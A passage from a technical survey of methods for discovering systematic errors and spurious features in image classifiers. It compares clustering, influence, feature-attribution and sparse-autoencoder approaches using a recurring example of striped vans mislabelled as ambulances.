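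To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues assembled 1,235 cases, each with a known group of inputs on which the classifier did badly. The cases covered photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, the group was rare in the training data. In others, a class was correlated with an irrelevant attribute, or many of the group's training labels were wrong. Domino identified the right group in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

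For classifiers trained on photographs, embeddings from two general-purpose networks, CLIP and BiT, recovered known groups more accurately than the classifier's own activations did. With either network, the share of the top ten images in the discovered group that belonged to the known group was nearly 15 percentage points higher. The gap was much smaller when the failure came from a correlation. If a classifier relies on a stripe to recognise ambulances, its activations have to represent the stripe, whereas they may not distinguish a rare type of vehicle from others. Searching the classifier's own activations is therefore a more reasonable choice for shortcuts than for other systematic errors.

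A baseline that used each cell of the confusion matrix as a group did better than the mixture model on groups caused by a correlation in photographs. This makes sense if a task has few classes. For example, if a classifier that detects birds relies on the sky, its false-positive cell will fill with pictures of empty skies. The cells are less useful when there are many classes, because one cell can mix errors with different causes.

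### Errors with the same influences in training

A classifier can misclassify similar-looking images for different reasons. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) group errors by cause. They treat two errors as having the same cause if the same training images made them more or less likely.

A vector listing every training image's influence on a test image would be very long. The researchers compress these vectors into influence embeddings, usually of 100 numbers. The dot product of a training image's embedding and a test image's embedding approximates the training image's influence on the test image. K-means clustering then groups the test images. It starts with K centres, assigns each test image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

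When the calculation covers only the last layer, and apart from a rescaling of the gradients, the similarity of two test images is

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′),

where x and x′ are their penultimate activations, y and y′ their true labels written as lists of zeros and a one, and p and p′ the predicted probabilities. Hanawa and colleagues' gradient measure combines the same two factors, but the true labels here avoid the problem of ranking an identical error last. If the classifier gives two striped vans an 80% probability of "ambulance" and 20% of "delivery van", the first factor is 1.28. If it gives one of them only 10% for "ambulance", and so labels it correctly, the factor falls to 0.16. The correctly labelled van therefore counts as eight times less similar, even with identical activations.

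Grouping images by their embeddings helps gather errors with a common cause, but the accuracy of such a group is a poor estimate of the accuracy on all striped vans, because correct predictions made with high confidence have embeddings close to zero and tend to fall outside the group.

K is hard to choose in advance, so Wang and colleagues also offer a version that splits the images repeatedly. The user sets a minimum size and a maximum accuracy for the groups, and the program keeps splitting, three ways at a time in their experiments, until each group meets both limits or is too small. They applied it to 5,000 ImageNet test images and a ResNet-18 that was right 69% of the time, with limits of at least 25 images and at most 40% accuracy per group. It returned 25 groups with 954 images in total. Based on the reported accuracies, these groups contain about 620 of the network's roughly 1,550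 errors. Some of the other 60% may also be systematic, since a group of 20 images with the same fault would be too small to qualify.

One group was mostly sidewinders, a kind of rattlesnake, which the network often labelled "horned viper". Another combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. To explain a group, the method lists its "opponents", the training images that increased the group's loss the most. For the group of snakes and clocks, the strongest opponents all showed a clock hand, which is long and thin like a vine snake. A search based on appearance alone might well have separated the snakes from the clocks.

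The bone-age experiment tested whether the method could recover a known cause. The task was to assign people to one of five age groups from an X-ray. In each of three runs, the researchers added a different signal (a tag, a stripe or a blur) to every training image of the mid-puberty class, left the test images unchanged and trained a ResNet-50. A network that relied on the added signal would fail on mid-puberty test images, which lacked it. In each run, the method returned two groups that met the same size and accuracy limits, and the worse one contained mid-puberty images. About 80% of that group's opponents were training images with the added signal.

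The experiment is less demanding than it sounds. Every mid-puberty training image had the signal, so the failing group was essentially a whole class, and a table of accuracy by class would also have exposed it. Because the signal and the class coincided completely in training, looking at the opponents could not reveal which of the two mattered. A person still had to notice the stripe. No test image contained the signal, so the experiment also could not produce an error like the van's, in which an image from another class carries the misleading feature.

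Two broader comparisons give a better idea of how well the method works. The first used the photographs among Domino's test cases. When the group was rare, the share of correct images among the method's top ten was 0.65, against 0.40 for Domino. When the cause was a correlation, it was 0.55 against 0.45. The second used SpotCheck, a set of artificial pictures in which a network has to detect a square and the researchers know where it fails. Plumb and colleagues' PlaneSpot clusters a two-dimensional summary of the penultimate layer together with the classifier's confidence.

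| Method | Known groups found | Reported groups that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 64% | 7% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% |
| PlaneSpot | 85% | 7% |
| Influence embeddings | 91% | 15% |

Influence embeddings found the most groups, but their rate of false groups was about twice PlaneSpot's. A false group can make a one-off error look systematic.

### HUDD and SAFE: clustering only the errors

Safety engineers often want a list of situations in which a system fails. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes HUDD, a method developed with the car-sensor company IEE. HUDD clusters only the misclassified images and compares them by relevance, which measures how much each unit contributed to the output.

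The calculation runs backwards from the class score. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has relevance 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two earlier units, they get relevance 4 and 2. The relevances of all the units in a layer form its heatmap. HUDD then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every error at every layer, and rescale the values of each layer to the range from 0 to 1.
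2. Compute the Euclidean distance between the heatmaps of every two errors.
3. Treat each error as a group of its own, then repeatedly merge the two groups whose union adds the least variance.
4. Choose the number of groups at the point where further splitting barely makes them tighter.
5. Keep the layer that gives the tightest groups.

The researchers tested HUDD on six networks, most of which monitor drivers. One network classified the direction of a person's gaze into eight classes and made 5,371 errors, which HUDD divided into 16 groups. In some groups, the gaze was close to the border between two classes. Another group contained eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no class. The network gave these images several different wrong labels, so a confusion matrix would have spread them across several cells. An engineer who looks at five images per group would see between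 1.5% and 23% of the errors, depending on the network.

HUDD needs access to the network's internal layers, which a company may not have if it bought the network from a supplier. SAFE, the method in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022), therefore replaces the heatmaps with features from VGG16, a separate network trained on ImageNet. It compresses each image's 512 features to 256 and clusters the errors with DBSCAN, which groups images in dense regions of any shape and leaves those in sparse regions ungrouped.

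Both teams used simulated images, so they knew the head angle, eyelid opening and other settings for every image. They considered a group to have a plausible cause if a setting known to be risky varied at least 50% less within the group than among all errors, and the setting's average in the group was close to a risky value. They also counted how many of the risky values at least one group had captured.

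| Network | Groups, HUDD | Groups, SAFE | Plausible cause, HUDD | Plausible cause, SAFE | Risky values captured, HUDD | Risky values captured, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 16 | 25 | 86% | 86% | 71% | 92% |
| Eyes open or closed | 14 | 26 | 57% | 100% | 50% | 64% |
| Head position | 17 | 24 | 88% | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The SAFE figures are medians over ten trained networks, while HUDD ran on only one of each because its distances take long to compute. SAFE looks clearly better, especially for open and closed eyes. But it also formed almost twice as many groups there, with about 15 images each, and images in small groups tend to vary less whatever the method. On real photographs, the automatic settings could produce very coarse groups. For example, SAFE divided the roughly 820 errors of a network that detects eyeglasses into two groups.

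More fundamentally, HUDD would group the van with errors for which the classifier used similar units, whereas SAFE would group it with errors that only produce similar activations in another network. A HUDD group is therefore evidence about how the classifier reached its answer.

### Groups that come from wrong labels

A tight group of errors may also come from wrong labels rather than from the classifier. Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022), in *Topological structure of complex predictions*, mapped a ResNet-50's predictions on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On the map they found a group of pictures labeled "cassette player" that showed cars. They suspect that the pictures came from advertisements for used cars that mentioned a cassette player. Counting errors by label would have made these look like a systematic failure on cassette players, but the correct response would have been to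 fix the labels.

The map starts from a graph that links each image to its nearest neighbours. The program first smooths the predicted probabilities by repeatedly mixing each image's values with the average of its neighbours' values. It then takes a set of images, finds the class whose probability varies most within the set, and splits the set into two overlapping halves, one with high values for that class and one with low values. Images not connected by any chain of links go into separate sets. The program keeps splitting until the sets are small or their predictions are nearly uniform.

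Each final set becomes a point on the map, and a line joins two points if their sets share an image. Further lines connect pieces that would otherwise be isolated. Unlike a plain list of groups, the map shows which groups border on each other and where the predictions change from one class to the next. The method also works on large datasets, taking about seven hours to compare two networks on 1.3 million ImageNet images.

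Wang and colleagues found a similar group among news articles. A language model's answers matched the official labels for only 3% of the group's 139 articles. It labelled most of them "business" instead of "science and technology". The articles were about companies such as Google and Intel, so "business" was at least as reasonable. A developer should therefore check the labels in an error group before looking for a shortcut, just as with a single query image.

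### What happens to isolated errors

The algorithms treat an error with no close companions very differently:

| Method | What limits the size of a group | What happens to an isolated error |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Total weight of at least 2% of the images | Stays outside the regions, or disappears inside a large one |
| Domino | The number of groups | Joins the group that fits it least badly |
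| Influence embeddings with a rule | At least 25 images in the experiments | Joins a group that the program doesn't report, or one that it does |
| HUDD | The number of groups | Joins a group |
| SAFE | A minimum number of neighbours | Usually counts as noise |
| Topological map | A minimum set size | Joins a neighbouring set |

Membership in a group is therefore weak evidence of a systematic error when the algorithm must assign every image to a group. Fahmy and colleagues acknowledge that HUDD can produce groups of unrelated images with no clear common cause. They call these "spurious clusters", using "spurious" in yet another sense. If the query van shares a group with a blurred tram, a wet road sign and a pink bicycle, the group probably consists of images that didn't fit elsewhere.

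DBSCAN comes closest to separating recurring errors from isolated ones, but the boundary depends on two settings, a distance ε and a number of images MinPts. An image is a core point if at least MinPts images, including itself, lie within ε of it. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same group, along with any other images within ε of a core point. DBSCAN labels all other images as noise. SAFE sets ε from the typical distances between nearest neighbours, and MinPts by testing which value gives the most compact and best separated groups. For the network that classifies head positions, it set MinPts to 9.

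Attaoui and colleagues illustrate the effect with ten images of an eye in an unusual position. With MinPts at 10 or less, the ten images form a group. With any higher value, all ten become noise. The nine mislabelled striped vans would behave the same way if they were all within ε of each other and far from every other error:

| MinPts | Result for the nine striped vans |
|---|---|
| 5 | One group |
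| 9 | One group |
| 10 | Nine noise points |

The classifier and its errors are the same in all three rows. A developer who read "noise" as "one-off" would reach the opposite conclusion after changing MinPts from 9 to 10. Halving the test set would also change the result, because only four or five of these errors would remain and clustering with a MinPts of 9 would no longer find them.

No minimum size is right for every group, because the evidence also depends on how many similar images the classifier labels correctly. If the normal error rate is 2%, three errors among three similar images would occur by chance with a probability of 0.000008, which is strong evidence of a pattern even after some allowance for the number of groups examined. At the same rate, nine errors among 450 similar images are what one would expect without any pattern. DBSCAN is run only on the errors, so it would more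 readily detect the group of nine. A sensible compromise is to set MinPts low, perhaps at 3, and then compare each small group with the correctly labelled images around it.

A fixed rule can exclude a systematic error in the same way. Wang and colleagues used a minimum of 25 images and a maximum accuracy of 40%. The striped vans fail both criteria, because there are only 20 of them and the classifier's accuracy on them is 55%.

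Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, measured how often methods of this kind miss rare failures. They took images that six networks had processed correctly and altered them until the networks failed, for example by blurring them, darkening them or adding a mask over the mouth. Because they knew the cause of each error, they could check whether 99 combinations of features, compression and clustering recovered it. They counted a cause as found if at least 90% of the errors in at least one group had that cause.

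The most reliable combinations used a general ImageNet network for the features, UMAP to reduce them to two numbers per image, and DBSCAN to form the groups. UMAP is designed to keep each image close to its original neighbours. The following figures all use VGG16 features with UMAP and differ only in the clustering algorithm. A cause was "rare" if it accounted for less than 18% of the errors.

| | DBSCAN | K-means |
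|---|---|---|
| Frequent causes found | 100% | 87% |
| Rare causes found | 85% | 46% |
| Average purity of groups, frequent causes | 100% | 96% |
| Average purity of groups, rare causes | 94% | 70% |

A group's purity is the share of its images that have the group's most common cause of error. K-means has no category for noise, so it spreads the images of a rare failure across other groups, which also makes those groups harder to interpret. DBSCAN loses some rare failures too, because it labels their images as noise or places them at the edges of larger groups.

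The results for DBSCAN are probably optimistic for a case like the van's. A cause with 10% of the errors counts as rare in this experiment, whereas nine striped vans among 2,000 errors make up less than 0.5%. Blur and darkness also change the whole image, which suits a general network. They put heatmaps at a disadvantage because the classifier can rely on different pixels in two blurred faces. Combinations that used heatmaps or autoencoders, which learn to compress images, had a median purity of only 65%. Heatmaps could well work better than a general network for a small stripe that one classifier has learned to rely on.

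To use such groups for a single error, the developer can repeat the clustering with several settings and more than one representation. If the query van is still grouped with other striped vans as MinPts increases from 3 to 9, with both the classifier's activations and those of an external network, the grouping is unlikely to be due to the choice of settings. If the van is grouped with different images each time, the developer can learn little about it from the groups.

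## Identifying the feature that the retrieved images share

The ten images closest to the striped van include five more striped delivery vans, a striped bus and a plain white van, all wrongly labelled "ambulance". They are close together because the network responds to them in similar ways, but the feature it responds to could be the stripe, the white paint, the boxy shape or something nobody has noticed, such as the grain of one camera.

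### Splitting the score into components

The "ambulance" score is a weighted sum, so a developer can split it exactly into the units' contributions, wᵢzᵢ. The obvious candidates for the shared feature are the units that contribute a lot for both the query and its neighbours. But single units are hard to interpret, because ResNet-50 has only 2,048 of them for 1,000 classes, so one unit often helps identify several classes and responds to quite different things.

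*Spurious Features Everywhere* therefore combines units, using a method called neural PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For one class, the method works as follows:

1. For every training image x of the class, compute the vector of contributions ψ(x), whose entries are wᵢzᵢ.
2. Subtract the class's average vector, ψ̄.
3. Find directions v₁, v₂ and so on, at right angles to each other, in order of how much the images vary along them.
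4. Split the score of any image into one part per direction:

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) · (vₗ · (ψ(x) − ψ̄)).

The parts add up to the whole score, apart from a constant that is the same for every image. Suppose the layer has only two units, and the van's contributions exceed the ambulance average by 3 and 1. With the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the first part is 1.4 × 2.6 = 3.64 and the second is 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. They add up to the total excess of 4, and nearly all of it comes from the first direction.

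To find out what a direction responds to, the researchers looked at the training images with the largest α and at heatmaps of the regions responsible. They also generated an image by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels, within a limit, to make α as large as possible. This produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network, so they used an adversarially robust one, which is trained to give the same answer despite small, deliberate changes to the pixels.

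For each ImageNet class, one study took the 128 directions along which the network's activations varied most. It generated an artificial image for each direction and kept the ten directions whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. A person then marked a direction as spurious if its artificial image mainly showed something other than the class object, the top training images for that direction all showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. This labeling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. For example, one direction for "hummingbird" corresponds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of that class's training images.

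The researchers call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the label without the object. Such a feature can make the network assign a class to images that belong to none, as when it labels graffiti "freight car" or eucalyptus leaves "koala". An ordinary test set contains few such images, so measuring accuracy on it or searching it for neighbours is unlikely to expose the problem. A harmful feature can also be one that two classes share unequally. Water jets appear in training images of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the network labels many fountains "fireboat". The van's stripe would be this second kind of feature, which a test set can reveal if it includes enough striped vans.

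To measure the effect, the researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features, each showing the feature without the object. They then estimated how often a classifier gives a real image of the class a higher probability for that class than it gives one of these photographs. The average for the robust network was 0.630, so it gave the photograph without the object the higher probability in about 37% of comparisons. This is partly due to how the photographs were selected, because the researchers kept only those that at least two of four classifiers mislabelled, and the robust network was one of the four. The best result, 0.943, came from a network trained on a larger version of ImageNet, in which bird feeders and eucalyptus are separate classes.

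The same split allows a correction, called SpuFix, that needs no retraining. It removes the spurious directions' positive parts from the class score:

new score = score − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0),

where the sum runs over the directions that people marked as spurious. For the robust network, SpuFix raised the average from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. To correct other networks, the researchers first had to find matching directions in them. A second robust network gained almost as much, going from 0.651 to 0.764, but networks without this kind of training gained much less. ConvNeXt-L, for instance, went from 0.803 to 0.819.

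A developer could use the same subtraction to diagnose errors. If one direction for "ambulance" seems to correspond to stripes, the developer subtracts that direction's contribution from the scores of the query and its seven mislabelled neighbours, then counts how many of the eight images lose the "ambulance" label. If most of them do, the errors probably share a cause.

Neural PCA describes variation within a class, so it can miss a feature that all the class's images share. If every ambulance in the training set had an orange stripe, the stripe would hardly vary, and subtracting the class average would mostly remove it. An earlier method ranks single units by their average contribution, so it might detect the stripe. But that method missed the bird feeder, because the top five units for "hummingbird" all responded to much the same images.

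### Features that predict an error

Another approach is to look for features that separate errors from correct predictions. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) does this with a tool called Barlow. Barlow describes every image by the penultimate-layer activations of a robust network, even when the classifier being studied is a different one. It then picks the 20 features that carry the most information about whether a prediction is wrong, and fits a decision tree that applies at most three yes-or-no tests to them for each image.

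For false positives, Barlow examines all images with the same predicted label. Of the ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 labelled "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, 20.9% were something else. The error rate rose to 31.8% among images that only weakly activated a feature that responds to dog collars, and these images accounted for 46% of the errors.

The missing collar is very unlikely to have caused the network to answer "Rhodesian ridgeback". More likely, the real ridgebacks in the data often wear collars, so images without one are more often mistakes. Similarly, a tree for "ambulance" might return "no blue light on the roof", which is true of nearly every image wrongly labelled "ambulance" but doesn't explain why the network chose that label.

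Barlow can also examine all images with the same true label, which is more useful for the van. Among the delivery vans in the invented test set, checking for a stripe would identify the group with the high error rate.

Grouping by true label also worked better on ImageNet. Singla and colleagues counted the classes that had a useful group, meaning one with an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the average and more than a fifth of the errors. With one question, Barlow found a useful group for 60% of classes when it grouped images by true label, but for only 21% when it grouped them by predicted label. With three questions, the figures were 90% and 65%, though more questions also mean more chances of finding such a group by luck. The experiment used training images because 50 validation images per class are too few.

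People still have to work out what a feature means. In one example, the images that activated a feature most strongly all contained sky, water and ground, and only the heatmaps showed that it responded to the ground. When 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined two groups of images, four could not describe the features for one of the groups. Some features mixed two things, such as sky and wires.

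### A last layer with fewer features

A class score with 2,048 contributions is hard to explain even if each feature is clear. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the network up to the penultimate layer and replace the last layer with one that uses few features. They choose its weights β to minimise

prediction error + λ · ( (1 − a)/2 · Σ βᵢ² + a · Σ |βᵢ| ),

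where a balances the two penalties and λ sets their strength. The penalty on absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to keep most of the accuracy.

| Features that the last layer may use | Accuracy, ordinary layer | Accuracy, sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| The ten with the largest weights for each class | 58.5% | 69.8% |
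| All except those ten | 55.2% | 10.8% |

Looking at only the ten most important features of the ordinary layer can be misleading, because the network still classifies more than half of the images correctly without them. People also understood the sparse layer better. Wong and colleagues showed annotators five features of a class without naming the class, and asked which of three photographs the network would score highest for it. The annotators were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing.

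The sparse layer also makes individual errors easier to trace. For over 30% of its errors on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. Wong and colleagues then asked annotators whether they could see that feature in the misclassified picture, without telling them the true or predicted class. The annotators saw it in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. In 60% of cases, they also thought it matched the picture better than the top feature of the true class did. The test seems to have used only errors that a single feature explains, so the 70.7% may not apply to other errors.

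For the van, the developer would look for a single feature that corrects the query's classification when set to zero, then set the same feature to zero for the eight other mislabelled striped vans. If this corrects seven of them, the errors very likely share a cause. If a different feature has to be set to zero for each van, the stripe is probably not the whole explanation. These results apply to the classifier with the new last layer, so the developer should first check that it makes the same errors as the original.

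To help annotators name a feature, Wong and colleagues also showed them strongly activating pictures from two classes, because pictures from one class have many things in common, most of which don't activate the feature. The van's neighbours can be compared in the same way. Five delivery vans share wheels, a windscreen and a cargo area, but a delivery van and a bus with the same wrong label have less in common, so the stripe they share is easier to notice.

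### Maps of activation space

These methods start from one class or one error. An activation atlas instead gives an overview of everything that a layer responds to. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built one for InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier:

1. Run a million training images through the network, and record the activations at one random position in each.
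2. Arrange the million vectors on a plane with UMAP, so that similar ones are close together.
3. Divide the plane into a grid, and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Generate an image that would produce each average, and label the cell with the class that it supports most.

The result looks like a map with regions for fur, water, fruit, text and so on. To compare two classes, the researchers arranged the cells by how much more they support one class than the other. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", a cell on the shark side looked partly like a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changed it to "baseball".

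They found a similar overlap between the air tanks of scuba divers and steam locomotives. When they tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, the label changed to the intended class about two times in five. They also compared the patches with random noise to check that the patches weren't simply covering up evidence for the original class.

Neighbouring images may share a feature that a person would never use to group them, as the baseball example shows. A map comparing "ambulance" with "delivery van" might show that the stripe detector also responds to traffic cones or paramedics' reflective jackets.

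A rare feature can easily disappear from an activation atlas because each cell shows an average. The layout also depends on the UMAP settings and grid size. Carter and colleagues point out that an atlas covers only the kinds of images used to make it. An atlas made without images of striped vans would not show how the network represents them.

### Middling activations

Neural PCA and Barlow both explain a feature using the images that activate it most. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) report in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* that these images can fail to reveal a shortcut the network has learned. They trained a network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts, using images in which squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images with the highest score for "square" were all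 large squares, in no particular place. Of six random images with a score near zero, three were other shapes on the left, which showed that the network had linked that position with squares.

This is probably because all the cues in an image with the maximum score agree, so no single cue stands out. When the score is near zero, the cues conflict. An oval on the left has the wrong shape but the right position, so its score is middling. Six images are a small sample, but the researchers also tested the idea on photographs. Their method, MID, takes the images with middling scores, removes those with doubtful labels and groups the rest by their penultimate activations. A person looks for groups that break a suspected pattern, and the last layer is then retrained on a balanced selection.

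One test used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which most water birds have a water background and most land birds a land background. The other used CelebA, photographs of celebrities in which very few of the blond people are men. Accuracy on the worst combination of class and attribute rose sharply:

| Data | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
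| Waterbirds | 68.4% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 90.9% |

For the van, the most typical ambulances are less useful because they have the stripe, the lights and the lettering all at once. Striped vehicles that only just get or only just miss the "ambulance" label are better for judging the effect of the stripe. However, errors of every kind are common near that boundary, so a group found there must still be compared with correctly labelled images, like any other group.

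### Defining a concept by hand

A developer who suspects the stripe can also make it measurable. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an interactive tool for this. The tool plots the images as points on a plane, shows the nearest neighbours of any point the user selects, and places errors and correct predictions for two classes side by side. Once the user notices a pattern, the tool cuts the images into segments. The user picks the segments that show the pattern, and the average of their activations becomes the vector that represents it.

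The tool then measures the concept's association and attribution. Association is how much more closely the concept matches the training images of one class than those of the other. Attribution is how strongly the scores of the misclassified images change in response to a small step in the concept's direction. A developer needs both measurements because the stripe might be common on the ambulances in the training set yet have no effect on the errors.

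The tool can also remove a concept c from an image's activation vector v:

v′ = v − (v · c / ‖c‖²) · c.

The new vector has no component in the concept's direction. In tests on several image collections, Ahn and colleagues found that removing a biased concept from the training images most associated with it improved accuracy, while removing it from random images reduced accuracy. The approach works only for patterns that the user has noticed and that fit within a segment, as a stripe does but a slight blur across the whole picture doesn't.

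### Sparse autoencoders

More recent work tries to find the concepts automatically. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the version that *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) uses to study false alarms about construction accidents, the calculation is

z = TopK(W₁(h − b₁) + b₂), ĥ = W₂z + b₁,

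where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ so that ĥ comes as close to h as possible. Here the dictionary has four times as many features as h has numbers, but only 32 of them are active at a time. With so few active features, each one has a better chance of standing for a single thing, such as a worker or an excavator. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis about the network that needs testing.

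In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) use transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what a network's layers compute rather than the activations at one point. Transcoders let them measure how strongly one feature drives another in a later layer. They weight each connection by how often both features are active together, because many strong connections link features that hardly ever occur in the same image.

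To check that these connections matter, they selected the ten most important features for each of 50 ImageNet classes, replaced their activations with averages and measured accuracy again:

| Network | Unchanged | Ten random features replaced | Ten selected features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| ViT, trained on labels | 70% | 66% | 44% |

The selected features matter, especially in CLIP. Replacing random features raised or lowered accuracy by up to six percentage points, so small differences in such a test are weak evidence. Chen and colleagues also use the connections to look for spurious correlations without human labels, and their correction beat earlier methods by 11.0% on Waterbirds.

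A single feature may still not be the whole cause. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a classifier of aircraft types. Blurring the parts of a picture associated with a feature usually weakened the evidence for the class more than blurring random parts did. Switching off the feature itself gave less clear results, and the study suggests that the classifier may spread the same evidence over several features. So if switching off a "stripe" feature had little effect on the van's label, the developer would have to switch off related features too before ruling out the stripe.

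The choice of layer causes a similar problem. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts are spread throughout the network. Early layers mostly pick up the spurious feature, while late layers mostly lose information about the real object. A dictionary for the penultimate layer alone could show that the van's activations resemble an ambulance's, but not where in the network the stripe began to affect them.

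*FailSAE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to predict when a model that combines images and text will fail. It compares the features active during correct and incorrect predictions. This is close to what a developer needs for the van, but a feature that predicts failure may only accompany the cause of the failure, as Barlow's missing collar does.

### Descriptions that a program writes and tests

Language models can caption a group of errors, but a fluent caption may be wrong. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a system that tests its own descriptions. SAIA uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to propose an attribute that a classifier may rely on, and runs experiments with generated or edited images. It then generates one set of images that should score high if the description is right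 and another that should score low. If the scores don't differ enough, SAIA revises the description and starts again, up to ten times, though two to four rounds are usually enough.

The researchers built 130 test models with 18 types of planted dependence. One model, for example, was a bird detector that responded fully only to birds on a beach. SAIA's descriptions improved with each round of revision and were better than those of systems that don't check their own conclusions. SAIA also found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

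This is good evidence that a program can describe a dependence without being told about it. But the planted models gave a low score whenever the object was missing, so the benchmark covers teachers missed outside a classroom but not empty classrooms labelled "teacher". The van error is like the empty classroom, because the model reported an object that wasn't there. The planted dependence also came from a separate detector that lowered the score, so the benchmark can't show whether activations would have revealed it.

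### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Most of these methods depend on a person recognising what matters in images or heatmaps. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can do this when they don't know what to look for. In its motivating example, an engineer receives a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

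The researchers planted one of three signals in all training images of one class: a small tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% switched to the class that had carried the signal in training, they counted the network as faulty. If fewer than 10% switched for every combination of signal and class, they counted it as clean.

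They then examined three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark the pixels that affected the answer. TCAV, a concept method, measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the user has defined with example images. Training-image rankings list the training images with the most influence on a prediction. Three measures describe how well an explanation works:

- Known signal: when an image contains the signal, does the faulty network's explanation point to it?
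- Cause for concern: on ordinary images without the signal, how similar are the explanations from the faulty and the clean network? If they are very similar, nothing warns the user.
- False alarm: on images with the signal, how similar are the two networks' explanations? If they are very similar, the user may accuse a clean network.

For heatmaps, the researchers scored similarity from 0 to 1, with 0.2 to 0.4 counting as weak and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for the tag in the bone-age task:

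| Heatmap method | Known signal (high is good) | Cause for concern (low is good) | False alarm (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The heatmaps usually marked the tag when it was present. But they often marked it for the clean network too, so a heatmap that highlights the van's stripe doesn't prove that the stripe mattered. All four methods had trouble with the blur.

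Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the middle column that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown signal. The numbers alone don't quite establish this, because by their own scale three of the four methods gave only weakly similar heatmaps for the two networks. But an engineer normally has no clean network to compare with, and a slightly odd heatmap of a hand without a tag doesn't suggest that tags are the problem.

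TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested specifically for each one. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, TCAV could not statistically distinguish the faulty networks from the clean ones.

In a study with 200 people, participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been told about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings:

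| Explanation | Clean network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV led people to reject the faulty network, and only when they had been warned. With the training-image ranking, the explanation most like a list of neighbours, the median rating was the same for the clean and faulty networks, whether or not people had been warned.

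Even a clear explanation may not convince everyone to reject a faulty network. An earlier study by much the same team, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), put all the birds in a training set in front of a sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The heatmaps correctly marked the background, and most of the 54 participants noticed that the heatmaps didn't highlight what they had expected. Yet the median ratings were 2 or 3 on the same scale, and some participants still recommended the network.

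### Whether comparing neighbours avoids the problem

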